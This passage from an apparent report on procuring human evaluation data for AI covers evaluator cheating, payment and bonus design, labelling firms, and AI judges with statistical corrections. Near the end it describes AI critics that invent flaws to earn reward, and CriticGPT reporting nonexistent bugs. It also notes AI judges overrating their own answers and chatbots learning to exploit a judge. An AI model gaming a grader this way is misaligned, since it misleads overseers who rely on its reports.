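Dawid and Skene's method, which needs no AI answers, did at least as well against the four weaker models. Those models' choices probably differed enough from people's that copying them looked like bad work. Only GPT-4's answers were good enough to pass for a careful evaluator's, and sorting helped a great deal against it. In the worst tenth of the simulated mixes of cheaters, the new method scored 77%, while none of the older ones exceeded 45%. On the comment labels, its lead over the best older method was only one or two points against GPT-4 but reached 12 points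 against some of the smaller models.

The first row is the most relevant to a buyer today, because copiers now have much stronger models than GPT-4. Its result is encouraging, but it comes from simulated cheaters who used AI on every item, whereas the people in Sehgal and colleagues' study mostly used it occasionally. As models get better at predicting what people prefer, careful readers will also share fewer judgments that the models don't predict. Some of those judgments could reflect a shared human bias. If evaluators judge by length and the model doesn't, they will score higher under the rule for doing so, unless the buyer also sorts the items by length.

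The method takes fairly little work to run, since sorting half of the items was nearly always enough to beat peer prediction without sorting. A buyer who doesn't know which model people might be using can score everyone against several models and keep each person's lowest score.

Zhang and colleagues tried a rougher version for written critiques, using reviews of 500 scientific papers. GPT-4 turned each review into 19 numbers, each showing whether the review praised, criticized or didn't mention one aspect of the paper. A program then removed whatever the review had in common with an AI-written review of the same paper and compared the rest with other people's reviews. This worked better than comparing the full reviews, but the researchers present it as only a first step.

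Some honest evaluators scored below the average cheater in these tests, perhaps because they had difficult items or unusual tastes, so a low score is a reason to audit someone's work but doesn't prove cheating. Because a few people probably account for most of the copying, the buyer should combine each person's scores over many weeks before choosing whom to audit.

### When to allow AI help

Veselovsky and colleagues warn against equating AI use with cheating. In their second experiment, people who were asked directly not to use AI wrote summaries that kept fewer key terms, even among the summaries that the classifier labeled as human-written. A ban can therefore reduce quality somewhat, and is worthwhile only when the buyer needs a person's own judgment.

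Preference comparisons are such a case, and so are ratings of how offensive or persuasive something is. Half of the researchers who answered this question in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey could accept AI for some purposes, most often for correcting grammar. About 12% said it was never acceptable, often arguing that a buyer who is satisfied with AI output has no reason to hire people. For a critique, it seems reasonable to let a specialist find the flaw and then use a chatbot to tidy the English. OpenAI's reviewers aren't allowed to do even that. This ban is easier to enforce, but it disadvantages good specialists who write poor English.

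Letting evaluators start from an AI's verdict is riskier. Schroeder and colleagues gave AI suggestions to some of their 410 annotators. The suggestions did not make people faster, but people felt more confident and adopted them often enough to change the distribution of labels. AI models appeared to perform better when graded against those labels. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) cites an experiment in which suggested labels made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. A buyer who wants both kinds of judgment can have evaluators record their own verdict before they see the AI's, and keep both verdicts.

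If the buyer allows some AI help, the instructions should give examples of what is and isn't acceptable, and evaluators should declare which tool they used and for what. People will do this only if they aren't punished for being honest. In the second experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, 31 workers left strong evidence of AI use, such as text from ChatGPT's web page, and only 11 of them admitted it. Mercor's policy of immediate removal gives contractors a strong reason to deny any AI use. A buyer could pay in full for declared help that the rules allow, and let someone who admits to a first breach redo the affected items.

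## Choosing how to pay evaluators

Gaming is easier to detect when evaluators gain little from shortcuts, and the payment rule largely determines how much they gain. Each common rule rewards something slightly different from good judgment.

| Payment | What it rewards | How an evaluator can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | Finished judgments | Guess, skim, or skip the hard items |
| Hourly pay | Time on the clock | Work slowly |
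| Pay per accepted finding | Findings that the buyer confirms | Send in anything that might pass |
| Pass-or-fail bonus | Reaching a set score | Ease off until just above the pass mark |
| Bonus that rises with the score | Each extra right answer | Learn to spot the test questions |
| Deposit or entry fee | Avoiding rejection | Keep quiet about doubtful but useful findings |

A buyer can combine them, for example by adding a quality bonus to hourly pay.

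### Piece rates and hourly pay

*Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, by Mao, Kamar and colleagues, compared three ways of paying people for the same task. Workers on Mechanical Turk studied graphs of a star's brightness and marked the short dips that a passing planet causes. Some graphs contained artificial dips, so the researchers knew the right answers. They randomly assigned each of 356 workers to earn 3.31 cents per graph, 1.97 cents per mark or 8 cents a minute. They had set these rates after a pilot so that hourly earnings would be roughly equal, and no one's pay depended on accuracy. Volunteers had already examined the same graphs without pay. The costs in the last column are calculated from the pay rates and the workers' average times and marks.

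| | Seconds per graph | Marks per graph | Marks that were right | Dips found | Cost per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per graph | 21 | 1.4 | 66% | 45% | 3.3 cents |
| Pay per mark | 28 | 1.9 | 64% | 49% | 3.7 cents |
| Pay per minute | 35 | 1.3 | 71% | 50% | 4.6 cents |
| Volunteers | 50 | 1.3 | 66% | 52% | None |

People paid per graph worked fastest and missed the most dips, especially on the hardest graphs. People paid per mark reported more dips, both real and imaginary. People paid by the minute marked the graphs most accurately, but each graph cost 40% more than under pay per graph. A buyer could have had seven people paid per graph look at each graph for the price of five paid by the minute, so paying by the minute is not obviously better value.

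Nobody exploited the pay rules as fully as they could have. Mao and colleagues required at least five seconds per graph, allowed at most eight marks, and ended a session after three minutes without activity. Within those limits, a purely selfish worker paid by time would have done almost nothing. The workers paid this way were inactive 15% of the time, compared with 10% in the other two groups. Most workers probably expected someone to check their work.

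Raising a piece rate seems to increase the amount of work people do but not its quality. Mao and colleagues describe a study by Mason and Watts (2009) in which people on Mechanical Turk could complete as many tasks as they liked at different rates of pay. People on higher rates did more tasks, but no more accurately. They also thought their work was worth more, so they did not feel better paid. Paying only for a completed bundle of tasks drew more effort than paying for each task.

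Piece rates can work very well if the buyer can trace bad work to the person who did it. In *Performance Pay and Productivity*, Lazear (1996) studied Safelite, the largest installer of car glass in the United States. In 1994 and 1995 it moved its installers from an hourly wage to about $20 per window, with a guaranteed minimum of around $11 an hour. Output per worker rose by 36%, after allowing for the month and year. The same person installed 20% more windows than before, and much of the remaining gain came from changes in who worked there. Pay per window fell from about $44 to $35. The published version (Lazear, 2000) puts the total rise in output at 44%. This was not a randomised experiment, and new managers had arrived shortly before, but the effect of pay is hard to dismiss because Lazear compared each worker's output with their own earlier output.

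Safelite could reward speed because a badly fitted windshield usually breaks soon, and the company's records showed who had fitted it. That installer had to redo the job unpaid and buy the replacement glass before getting any more paid work. Because most bad jobs were discovered, the penalty could be far smaller than one that depends on occasional audits. Safelite also had a second system, which gave the unpaid repair to a random colleague in the same shop and relied on that colleague's annoyance to discourage bad work. This system would be a poor model for evaluators who work alone and never meet.

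The piece rate also made the most productive installers less likely to leave than the others. With preference comparisons, the fastest evaluators may be the ones guessing, so a piece rate could encourage them to stay.

Mercor's *Incentive Structures*, which promotes the company's own hourly model, lists further problems with piece rates. Evaluators skip long or difficult items, so the finished data contains too many easy ones. The buyer also has to renegotiate the price whenever the instructions change. For hourly pay, Mercor suggests watching for unusually slow evaluators or capping the paid time per task, though it warns that a cap discourages people from taking complex items.

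### Paying for findings

Paying only for confirmed findings is an improvement on paying for every mark, but it gives people no reason to hold back a doubtful finding once they have written it up. The buyer can supply one by taking back some money for each rejected finding. If w is the reward, f the forfeit and p the chance of confirmation, sending in a finding pays on average when

p × w > (1 − p) × f, or p > f / (w + f)

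If evaluators earn $20 when a submission is right and forfeit $5 when it is wrong, they gain on average by submitting anything with more than a 20% chance of being right. A $20 forfeit raises that threshold to 50%.

The buyer can choose the threshold by comparing the cost of checking a finding with the value of a real one. If a check costs $40 and a real finding is worth $200, any finding with at least a 20% chance of being real is worth checking, so a $20 reward and a $5 forfeit would suit. A much larger forfeit would stop people from reporting subtle problems they weren't sure about. The method relies on people judging their own chances sensibly, which many of the people who sent reports to curl did not do.

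### Bonuses for good work

The best evidence on quality bonuses comes from an experiment by Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*. They planted 20 spelling mistakes in an article of 500 to 700 words and asked 1,000 people on Mechanical Turk to find them. Everyone could earn 50 cents. Some were offered another dollar if they found at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found, and they found 1.3 more mistakes on average than people with no bonus. A third group got the extra dollar however many mistakes they found, and did just as well as those who had to earn it.

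That seems to contradict Mason and Watts. Ho and colleagues suggest that people fear a buyer will reject poor work, so higher pay gives them more to lose. In support of this, people without a bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes when they learned that finding one was enough to get paid. Higher pay may do little for quality once people know exactly how much work they must do to get paid, or when the task is so easy that they do it well anyway.

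The quality bonus was still better value, because only about half of the people offered it earned it, so it cost an average of 47 cents per person instead of a dollar. In a second task, where people judged whether pairs of pictures were identical, those offered a $1 quality bonus did better than those paid a flat $1.50.

The bonus has to be large enough to notice. On the spelling task, five cents made almost no difference, while workers found about 1.4 more mistakes for each extra dollar of bonus. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, found that the size of a bonus alone affected neither quality nor effort. But Ho and colleagues point out that the smallest bonus in that study was already four times the base pay, and that everyone could earn one. Yin, Chen and Sun also found that quality rose when the bonus went up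 from one task to the next and fell when it went down, so a buyer who starts with a generous bonus and later cuts it should expect worse work.

Shaw, Horton and Chen compared many incentives for good work on Mechanical Turk. According to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), workers with no special incentive averaged 2.08 correct answers, and the two best schemes each raised that by almost half an answer. One scheme docked workers' pay for disagreeing with others. The other, Bayesian truth serum, is related to peer prediction and also asks people to guess how others will answer. Both probably carry some of the same risk of rewarding conformity.

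Bonuses help only if trying harder improves the result. Ho and colleagues saw no clear benefit when people transcribed handwriting or short clips of heavily accented speech. The handwriting was easy, and people got 95% of the words right without a bonus. For the speech they got only 75%, which left plenty of room to improve, but a bonus doesn't help people hear words they can't make out. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues similarly found that even very high stakes did not come close to removing people's biases on any task they tested.

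Ho and colleagues recommend a small pilot at fixed pay to see whether people who spend longer do better. On the spelling task, people found 0.42 more mistakes on average for each extra minute they spent, but on the transcription task, slower workers were no more accurate. A buyer of preference comparisons could plot reading time against scores on known-answer questions. The relationship might be strong for long factual answers and absent for short replies to a greeting. A positive relationship wouldn't prove that spending more time improves accuracy, since conscientious people may be both slower and more accurate, but finding no relationship would be a good reason to spend the bonus money on training instead.

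### A pass mark of 34 out of 40

Most quality bonuses have a pass mark, and people who know the mark can aim for it. Suppose an evaluator judges a batch of 800 comparisons for a fixed fee. The buyer hides 40 known-answer questions in the batch and pays a $400 bonus for at least 34 right answers. As before, an evaluator with attention share η gets each one right with probability 0.50 + 0.45η, and careful reading takes 220 seconds longer per item than guessing. At $7.50 an hour, the extra time needed to read the whole batch carefully is worth $367.

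The alternative is a linear bonus, which changes by the same amount for every right answer. It could pay $22.22 for each right answer above 20, the number a guesser expects to get, and subtract the same amount for each one short of 20. A fully careful evaluator expects 38 right answers, so both bonuses pay about $400 for careful work.

The last two columns show how much the evaluator gains or loses by slacking instead of reading everything, counting both the time saved and the expected loss of bonus.

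| Attention share | Chance of passing | Value of time saved | Gain from slacking, pass-or-fail | Gain from slacking, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.7% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 90% | 92% | $37 | +$6 | −$3 |
| 80% | 68% | $73 | −$55 | −$7 |
| 60% | 15% | $147 | −$190 | −$13 |

Under the pass-or-fail bonus, the evaluator does best by reading about 94% of the items, which gives a 97% chance of passing and leaves the evaluator $11 better off than reading everything. Skipping many more items would be expensive. Under the linear bonus, each skipped item loses the evaluator slightly more than it saves. Neither bonus would work for someone whose time is worth more than about $8.50 an hour, because guessing on everything would pay better.

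A longer test makes the problem worse if the pass mark stays at 85%. Suppose the buyer combines ten batches into one test of 400 questions, with a pass mark of 340 and a $4,000 bonus. Luck affects the percentage score less on a longer test, so the evaluator can safely aim closer to the pass mark, which takes reading 78% of the items to reach on average. The most profitable share of items to read drops from 94% to about 86%.

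The longer test lowers the chance of failing only from about 3% to 1%, because the evaluator responds by putting in less effort. Someone who read 94% of the items would almost never fail it. The buyer can restore the lost effort by raising the pass mark, but this brings back some of the risk that good work will fail through bad luck.

### What the contract theory adds

Liu and colleagues worked out how quickly each kind of bonus improves as the buyer checks more items. They measure the buyer's loss against an ideal in which the buyer can see the attention share directly and pay for exactly the amount of care worth buying. The loss arises because people dislike risk, so they need higher average pay to accept a job where bad luck can cost them a bonus.

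With n checked items, the loss shrinks in proportion to

1/√(n log n) for a pass-or-fail bonus, and 1/n for a linear one

Going from 40 checked items to 400 would cut the loss to a tenth with a linear bonus, but only to a quarter with a pass-or-fail bonus. To halve the loss, the buyer would need about 80 items with a linear bonus and about 120 with a pass-or-fail bonus. These figures come from long-run rates that leave out constant factors, so they don't prove that a linear bonus is better at 40 items. Liu and colleagues prove that no payment rule can make the loss shrink faster than 1/n.

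The pass mark causes the difference. An extra right answer earns nothing unless it carries the evaluator over the mark, so the evaluator has reason to read carefully mainly within a narrow band of scores around it. As the number of questions, n, grows, the band narrows and the evaluator settles closer to the mark, at a distance roughly proportional to √(log n / n). In their paper on known-answer questions, Liu and colleagues call this "shrinking" effort and show that it occurs with a broad class of tests. If effort stayed fixed, the chance of failing a good evaluator would fall exponentially as the buyer added questions.

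These results depend mainly on two assumptions. The first is that evaluators are risk averse. If they cared only about their average pay, the buyer would not have to compensate them for the risk of bad luck, and a suitable linear bonus would reach the ideal with any number of checked items. The second is that evaluators can adjust their effort by any small amount. If they could only choose between reading everything and reading half, a pass mark set between the scores expected from each would distinguish them, and the loss under a pass-or-fail bonus would shrink exponentially as more items were checked. Liu and colleagues reasonably consider gradual adjustment more realistic. In their model, the buyer also has to know how burdensome the evaluator finds the effort, which a real buyer can only estimate.

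Clear-cut questions help with both kinds of bonus. As before, c measures how clear-cut an item is. By their formula, one question with c = 0.9 is worth seven or eight with c = 0.5 for someone who reads 90% of the items.

There is some evidence that evaluators work less hard when the target is low and they know what it is. In another experiment, Ho and colleagues offered a $1 bonus to people who found at least 25% of the mistakes that others found, a target that could not exceed five mistakes. Those people found 1.9 more mistakes than people who were simply told to find five. The group told to find five even seems to have done slightly worse than people with no bonus. They hadn't stopped reading sooner, so perhaps they read less closely. A target of 75% worked about as well as 25%, but a target of 100% brought no clear improvement, possibly because some people gave up.

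A buyer who likes the simplicity of a pass mark can set several, such as an extra $100 at each of 32, 34, 36 and 38 right answers. This comes close to a linear bonus and is easy to explain. Luck would still move a careful evaluator's score by one or two answers, so it makes sense to keep the bonus to a modest share of total pay. For most preference comparisons, a sensible starting point is decent hourly pay plus a bonus like this. The bonus will do little good if evaluators can get the test answers from a chatbot.

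A pass mark works better for deciding whether to return a newcomer's deposit, since the buyer mainly wants to keep out people who guess. Suppose newcomers pay $20 and get it back if they answer at least 34 of their first 40 test questions correctly. Someone who guesses every answer has about four chances in a million of getting the money back, and has to pay again after opening a new account. A careful evaluator loses the deposit 0.3% of the time, at an average cost of seven cents. Many capable people can't spare $20, however. Holding back part of the first week's pay instead would ease this problem. A dishonest buyer could also fail people to keep their money, which could be addressed by having a third party hold the deposit.

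### Does pay drive out care?

Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, argue that buyers rely too heavily on schemes like these. In their view, payment and close control reduce people's interest in a task. Quality drops, buyers respond with more money and control, and workers focus on finding shortcuts such as chatbots. Santy and colleagues would rather design tasks that people want to do, including games, and use payment sparingly. They point out that unpaid contributors do some of the best work on Wikipedia and open-source projects.

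Their main psychological evidence is a 1973 experiment with preschool children who already liked drawing. Children who had been promised a reward spent less of their free time drawing afterwards than the others did, and their drawings received slightly lower ratings. This is a good reason not to start paying people for something they already enjoy. It is less relevant to rating chatbot answers all week, because few people would do that for fun. A buyer who keeps paying also has little reason to worry about what evaluators do in their free time.

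The bonus experiments count against a strong version of the argument. Quality bonuses improved work on two of Ho and colleagues' tasks and did no measurable harm on the other two. But the tasks took only minutes, and Santy and colleagues are mostly concerned with effects over months. Ho and colleagues also cite an experiment in which students offered a tiny bonus for right answers on an IQ test did worse than students offered nothing, while those offered a large one did better. That fits the idea that money can displace other motives. It also suggests that small payments can be worse than none, which counts against the advice to pay sparingly.

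The planet search is a more direct test, because volunteers and paid workers studied the same graphs. Overall, the two groups did about equally well. Volunteers found slightly more of the dips than hourly workers did, but also made more false marks. On the hardest graphs, where one would expect real interest to help, volunteers' marks were right more often than those of workers on either piece rate. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the volunteers included dedicated amateur astronomers and used a different version of the website.

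Paid workers also cared about quality. Many stopped working on the planet task because they weren't sure they were doing it well. Some feared a rejection that would damage their record, but others worried about giving the researchers bad data. Clear instructions and quick feedback would probably have kept some of them working.

But buyers can't easily create such motives. In the experiment by Shaw and colleagues, social and psychological incentives had no measurable effect. Wikipedia's editors choose subjects they care about, whereas a buyer needs judgments on every item in its queue. Enthusiasts may also be the wrong people to ask about what the public prefers. Santy and colleagues' advice seems most useful for difficult and interesting work, such as finding errors in a proof, where a buyer could recruit people who like the subject and still pay them properly.

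### Labelling firms

Many AI developers buy judgments through a labelling firm, and a firm that earns a fixed price per item has the same reason to hurry as a worker on a piece rate. Suppose it charges $2.50 per comparison and pays its evaluators $30 an hour. If an evaluator spends four minutes on a comparison, labour costs $2 and the firm keeps 50 cents. If the evaluator spends one minute, the firm keeps $2. The firm can rush evaluators even while paying them by the hour, for instance by setting quotas. So a buyer who insists on hourly wages for evaluators but pays the firm per item removes the evaluators' own incentive to hurry but leaves the firm's in place.

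Mercor makes a similar criticism of its competitors. It argues that a vendor paid a fixed price per item will look for the cheapest labour, review as little as it can and keep quiet about how it produces the data. Mercor instead charges a fixed percentage on top of evaluators' pay, which it says removes the incentive to choose less skilled people. It admits that a vendor charging this way may recommend people who are more qualified than the job requires. With a 20% fee, the vendor makes $6 an hour from an evaluator paid $30 an hour and $12 from a specialist paid $60. The vendor also earns more for every extra hour, so it has little financial reason to hurry a slow team, although Mercor attributes slowness mainly to the evaluators' incentives.

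Linear bonuses suit firms better than individuals. If a firm has 200 evaluators and each answers 40 known-answer questions, the buyer can score the firm on 8,000 answers. A firm whose true average is 95% would score between 94.5% and 95.5% about 95% of the time. Because luck affects the score so little, the firm needs little compensation for risk, and the buyer can tie a large part of the price to the score. This gives the firm good reason to find its weak evaluators, and it knows far more about them than the buyer does.

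The buyer has to insert the test questions itself and keep the answers secret, because a firm that runs its own test can coach its workers or report only the good results. The contract can also require the firm to redo failed batches at its own expense, as Safelite's installers did. If the firm is judging its own customer's product, a quality bonus won't remove the temptation to please that customer. Payment from a central pool, as in Gujarat, would help more.

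A firm can also pass its losses down by withholding wages from whoever happened to work on a failed batch. Those evaluators would then carry a risk the firm was better able to bear, and the careful ones might leave. To guard against this, a buyer can ask to see the workers' pay terms before signing and require a minimum hourly wage in the contract.

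## Dividing a budget between cheap and reliable evaluation

With a fixed budget, a buyer can pay several ordinary evaluators to judge each item, pay one expert, or let an AI judge score everything and have people check a sample. The right mix depends on prices, how often the cheap evaluators make the same mistakes, and whether the buyer needs each verdict to be right or only the average.

### What repetition buys

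Suppose three evaluators are each right 75% of the time and their errors are unrelated. All three are right on 42% of items and exactly two on another 42%, so the majority is right 84% of the time. The table shows how the result changes with more evaluators and when evaluators share a shortcut, such as picking the longer answer. It assumes the shortcut is also right 75% of the time.

| Evaluators per item | Unrelated errors | Same shortcut on half the items | Same shortcut on every item |
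|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 84% | 80% | 75% |
| 5 | 90% | 82% | 75% |
| 9 | 95% | 85% | 75% |

If all evaluators take the shortcut on every item, a majority vote of nine is no more accurate than a single evaluator. If they take it on half the items, adding evaluators cannot raise the majority vote's accuracy above 87.5%.

An expert who is right 95% of the time is as accurate as nine of these evaluators combined, at their best. At the 50-cent piece rate used earlier, nine judgments cost $4.50, slightly more than the $4 that an expert earning $60 an hour would charge for four minutes. But an evaluator who spends four minutes reading for each 50-cent judgment earns only $7.50 an hour. At $22.50 an hour, a careful judgment costs $1.50, so three cost $4.50, which is more than the expert charges, and they are right less often. Collecting several judgments of the same item is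 good value only when ordinary evaluators are much cheaper than an expert or nearly as accurate.

For training data, it is usually better to judge more items once each than to judge fewer items repeatedly. The number of comparisons needed to detect a preference falls with the square of the margin over a coin flip. One evaluator who is right 75% of the time has a margin of 25 points, and a majority of five has about 40, so the majority verdict is worth around 2.5 single judgments but costs as much as five. Repeated judgments make more sense for a safety rating or a test set, where someone will rely on the individual verdict.

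### AI judges as the cheap option

An AI judge costs far less than paid human evaluators. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists April 2026 prices for 21 models, from $0.15 to $5 per million tokens of input (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). If a prompt and two answers come to 2,000 tokens, judging 10,000 comparisons in both orders costs between $6 and $200, plus the cost of the judge's output.

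*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compares AI and human judgments on yes-or-no classification tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text is about gun control. Thirteen AI models and the three authors, all PhD students, classified the same 100 texts per study using the same written instructions. In addition, 165 recruited crowd workers each classified 20 texts from one study.

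The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for more than two people. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their alpha averaged 0.61, and all but the oldest AI model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven, the students' alpha averaged only 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. On the 20-text samples, agreement with the students averaged 0.33 for the AI models and 0.20 for the crowd workers. The AI models agreed with the students more than the crowd workers did on 11 of the 14 tasks.

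For two of the studies, five political scientists with relevant expertise also classified the texts that the crowd had classified. The AI models mostly agreed on half of these texts and were divided on the other half. The table shows how often two people, or a person and an AI model, gave the same answer.

| | Two experts | Expert and AI | Expert and student | Expert and crowd worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
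| AI models mostly agreed | 93% | 90% | 90% | 68% |
| AI models were divided | 60% | 56% | 56% | 66% |

The first row favours the AI models somewhat, because the researchers chose those texts for their agreement. In the second row, crowd workers matched the experts slightly more often than the experts matched each other, but this may well be chance, since there were only 20 texts.

This is good evidence that current AI models can replace crowd workers in applying written rules to a text. It is weaker evidence about trained specialists, since the students had no practice round and never discussed difficult cases. The tasks also asked what a text says, so the result may not apply to preference comparisons, which ask what people like. When the researchers rewrote the instructions for one task, the students' agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, so a buyer should probably improve the instructions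 before paying for more evaluators.

### Biases that repetition doesn't remove

AI judges tend to prefer their own answers, which is one of their best-documented systematic errors. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote which. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places.

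The possibility that a model sees merits in its own answer that others miss can't fully explain the result. The eight places average 4.5, but the reported gap implies that judges put their own answers at about 3.4 on average, so they must have overrated them by roughly one place. Hiding the names doesn't fix this, since the bias was slightly smaller when the judges could see which model had written each answer. A buyer comparing chatbots should avoid using any of them as the judge.

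Some AI judges also favour an answer because it comes first or second. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick each position half the time. The least biased judge was off by 0.2 percentage points and the most biased by 19. Two judges gave almost exactly the same verdicts when asked again but had position biases above 10 points. Consistency is therefore weak evidence that an AI judge is reliable, as it is for a person who always clicks on the left. The buyer can ask for each verdict in both orders and treat a contradiction as a tie.

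Evidence on whether judges favour longer answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict for any of the 21 judges. Longer answers are often more complete, so a good judge should pick them more than half the time. The correlation is therefore surprisingly low, and the measure may be missing something. *Judging the Judges* (2026) checked which answer in each pair was longer and found that most of its five judges favoured length, while one preferred concise answers. A buyer can test a judge by adding filler to some answers and seeing whether they win more often.

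A judge's score on a public benchmark is a poor guide to its performance on other material. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on human preferences and twentieth on questions with objectively correct answers. On the preference set, the judges matched the human verdict on 79% to 85% of pairs, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues present this gap as a warning about raw agreement. Part of the gap probably comes from ties, which they left out of the agreement percentages.

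Adding more AI judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared them with the majority view of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With φ at 0.39, the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9% of the items.

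The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On two similar tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. The comparison slightly favors the single judge, because a buyer needs human verdicts to find out which judge is best. A mixed panel may also reduce the effect of each model's preference for its own answers. Still, a buyer would do better to spend the money for a tenth AI judge on human judgments.

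### Correcting the AI's total with a human sample

A buyer can get an unbiased average score even from a biased AI judge. The AI scores every item, people re-judge a random sample, and the buyer subtracts the AI's average error on that sample from its average score across all items. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

Suppose the AI approves 80% of 10,000 items. On a random sample of 200, it approves 79% and people approve 72%. The AI is therefore about seven points too generous, and the corrected figure is

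80% − (79% − 72%) = 73%

The margin of error depends on how often the AI and people disagree about the same item, which the two approval rates don't reveal. A seven-point gap could come from 7% disagreement, all in one direction, or from much more disagreement that partly cancels out. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of the corrected figure. For 95% confidence it leads to a margin of

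1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/N + (d − b²)/n )

where p is the share of the N items that the AI approves, n is the size of the human sample, d is the share of the sample on which the AI and people disagree, and b is the gap between their approval rates. If they disagree on 9% of the sample, the second term is (0.09 − 0.0049)/200 and the margin is 4.1 points. The 200 human judgments on their own would give 72%, plus or minus 6.2 points.

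With enough disagreement, the correction does more harm than good. Chen and colleagues therefore also analyse a version that gives the AI's scores a weight between zero and one:

people's rate on the sample + weight × (AI's rate on all items − AI's rate on the sample)

A weight of one gives the plain correction, and a weight of zero ignores the AI. The best weight depends on how closely the AI's verdicts track people's. The last column of the table shows how many human judgments it would take, without the AI, to get the same precision as the weighted version.

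| Disagreement on the sample | Margin, plain correction | Margin, best weight | 200 human judgments are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 4.1 points | 4.0 points | About 480 |
| 17% | 5.7 points | 5.2 points | About 290 |
| 25% | 6.9 points | 5.9 points | About 220 |

A buyer who skips the correction would report 80% with a margin of error of less than one point, even though that figure is wrong by seven points.

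Averaging several AI judges doesn't prevent their biases from producing false findings, as Arawjo (2026) shows in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. He averaged the scores that six AI models from different companies gave to 860 student essays on four topics. Trained human raters' scores for these essays did not differ significantly by topic. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the AI average agreed with the human scores well enough (a weighted kappa of 0.66) for most researchers to trust it. But a standard test on the AI scores found a difference between topics that chance would produce only about twice in 10,000 times. The AI judges had overrated one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated another by 0.06. After correction using the human sample, the difference was no longer significant. Over 300 repeated draws of that sample, the corrected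 method reported a false difference 3.7% of the time.

The essay example also shows why the buyer needs a separate human sample for each group being compared. If an AI judge prefers its own model's answers, a single correction for all chatbots would leave that advantage in place. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human judgments per group. He also advises against using an AI judge when the squared correlation between its scores and human scores is below 0.2, and suggests aiming for at least 0.4. The judge in the table's first row (0.6) exceeds that target, while the one in the last row (0.1) falls below the minimum.

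As with other audits, people must re-judge the sample without seeing the first verdict. In an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, the majority of unaided annotators chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested. When annotators could see the suggestions, the share rose to between 81% and 87%, and GPT-4's measured accuracy rose from 0.47 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A sample would therefore make the AI look nearly unbiased if the people judging it saw the AI's verdicts or covertly asked the same AI.

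The correction fixes the average but doesn't show which individual verdicts are wrong. It can also go out of date. If a developer trains a chatbot to score well with the AI judge, the chatbot will probably learn to produce whatever the judge overrates, and the buyer will need a new human sample.

The savings are also limited. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when the judge is no more capable than the model it judges, no correction can cut the number of human judgments needed by more than half. This matters most to the developers of the strongest models, who may have no better model to use as a judge.

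### How many items to re-judge

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out how to divide a budget when items are plentiful and the buyer wants the most precise average. For yes-or-no verdicts, the share of items that people should re-judge is

√( (AI cost / human cost) × d / (V − d) )

Again, d is the rate of disagreement, and V is the variance of the human verdicts, which is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.20 in the example. If an AI verdict costs $0.02 and a human verdict costs $4, people should re-judge 6% of the items when d is 9% and 16% when d is 17%. Once d reaches about 20%, the buyer should drop the AI and use only people.

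In a test on comparisons between two chatbots, Angelopoulos and colleagues reached a given precision for about 40% of the usual cost. The "reliable" rater in that test was an AI model, and a smaller model was imitating it, so the saving could well be smaller with human raters.

They also tried re-judging more of the items the cheap rater was likely to get wrong. In theory, the share of items re-judged should rise with the square root of the error rate, so people would check items with a 16% error rate twice as often as those with a 4% rate. The buyer must then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Targeting items this way added little in most of their tests, because the cheap rater's confidence was a poor guide to its errors. Disagreement between several AI models may be a better guide, since Nakamura and colleagues found that it was about three times as high on texts that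 divided the students.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the correction to rankings of many models, where the buyer uses earlier results to choose the next pair to compare.

### AI critics rewarded for each flaw

Developers also use AI models to write critiques, and they can train these critics by rewarding them for each flaw that a grader accepts. This creates the same incentive as the bug bounty, except that making an extra claim takes an AI critic even less effort than it took the people who sent reports to curl.

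Suppose a grader accepts every real flaw and 20% of invented ones. If a critic earns one point per accepted flaw and loses nothing for rejected ones, adding ten invented flaws earns it two points on average, so training would favour critics that invent flaws. A penalty for each rejected flaw can make this unprofitable, as it can for people. Here the penalty has to exceed a quarter of a point, but if critics learn to get half of their invented flaws accepted, it has to exceed one point.

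In 2024, OpenAI found that CriticGPT, a model it trained to find bugs in computer code, caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did but also reported some that did not exist. Contractors had planted bugs and rated the model's critiques. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent bugs than it did alone.

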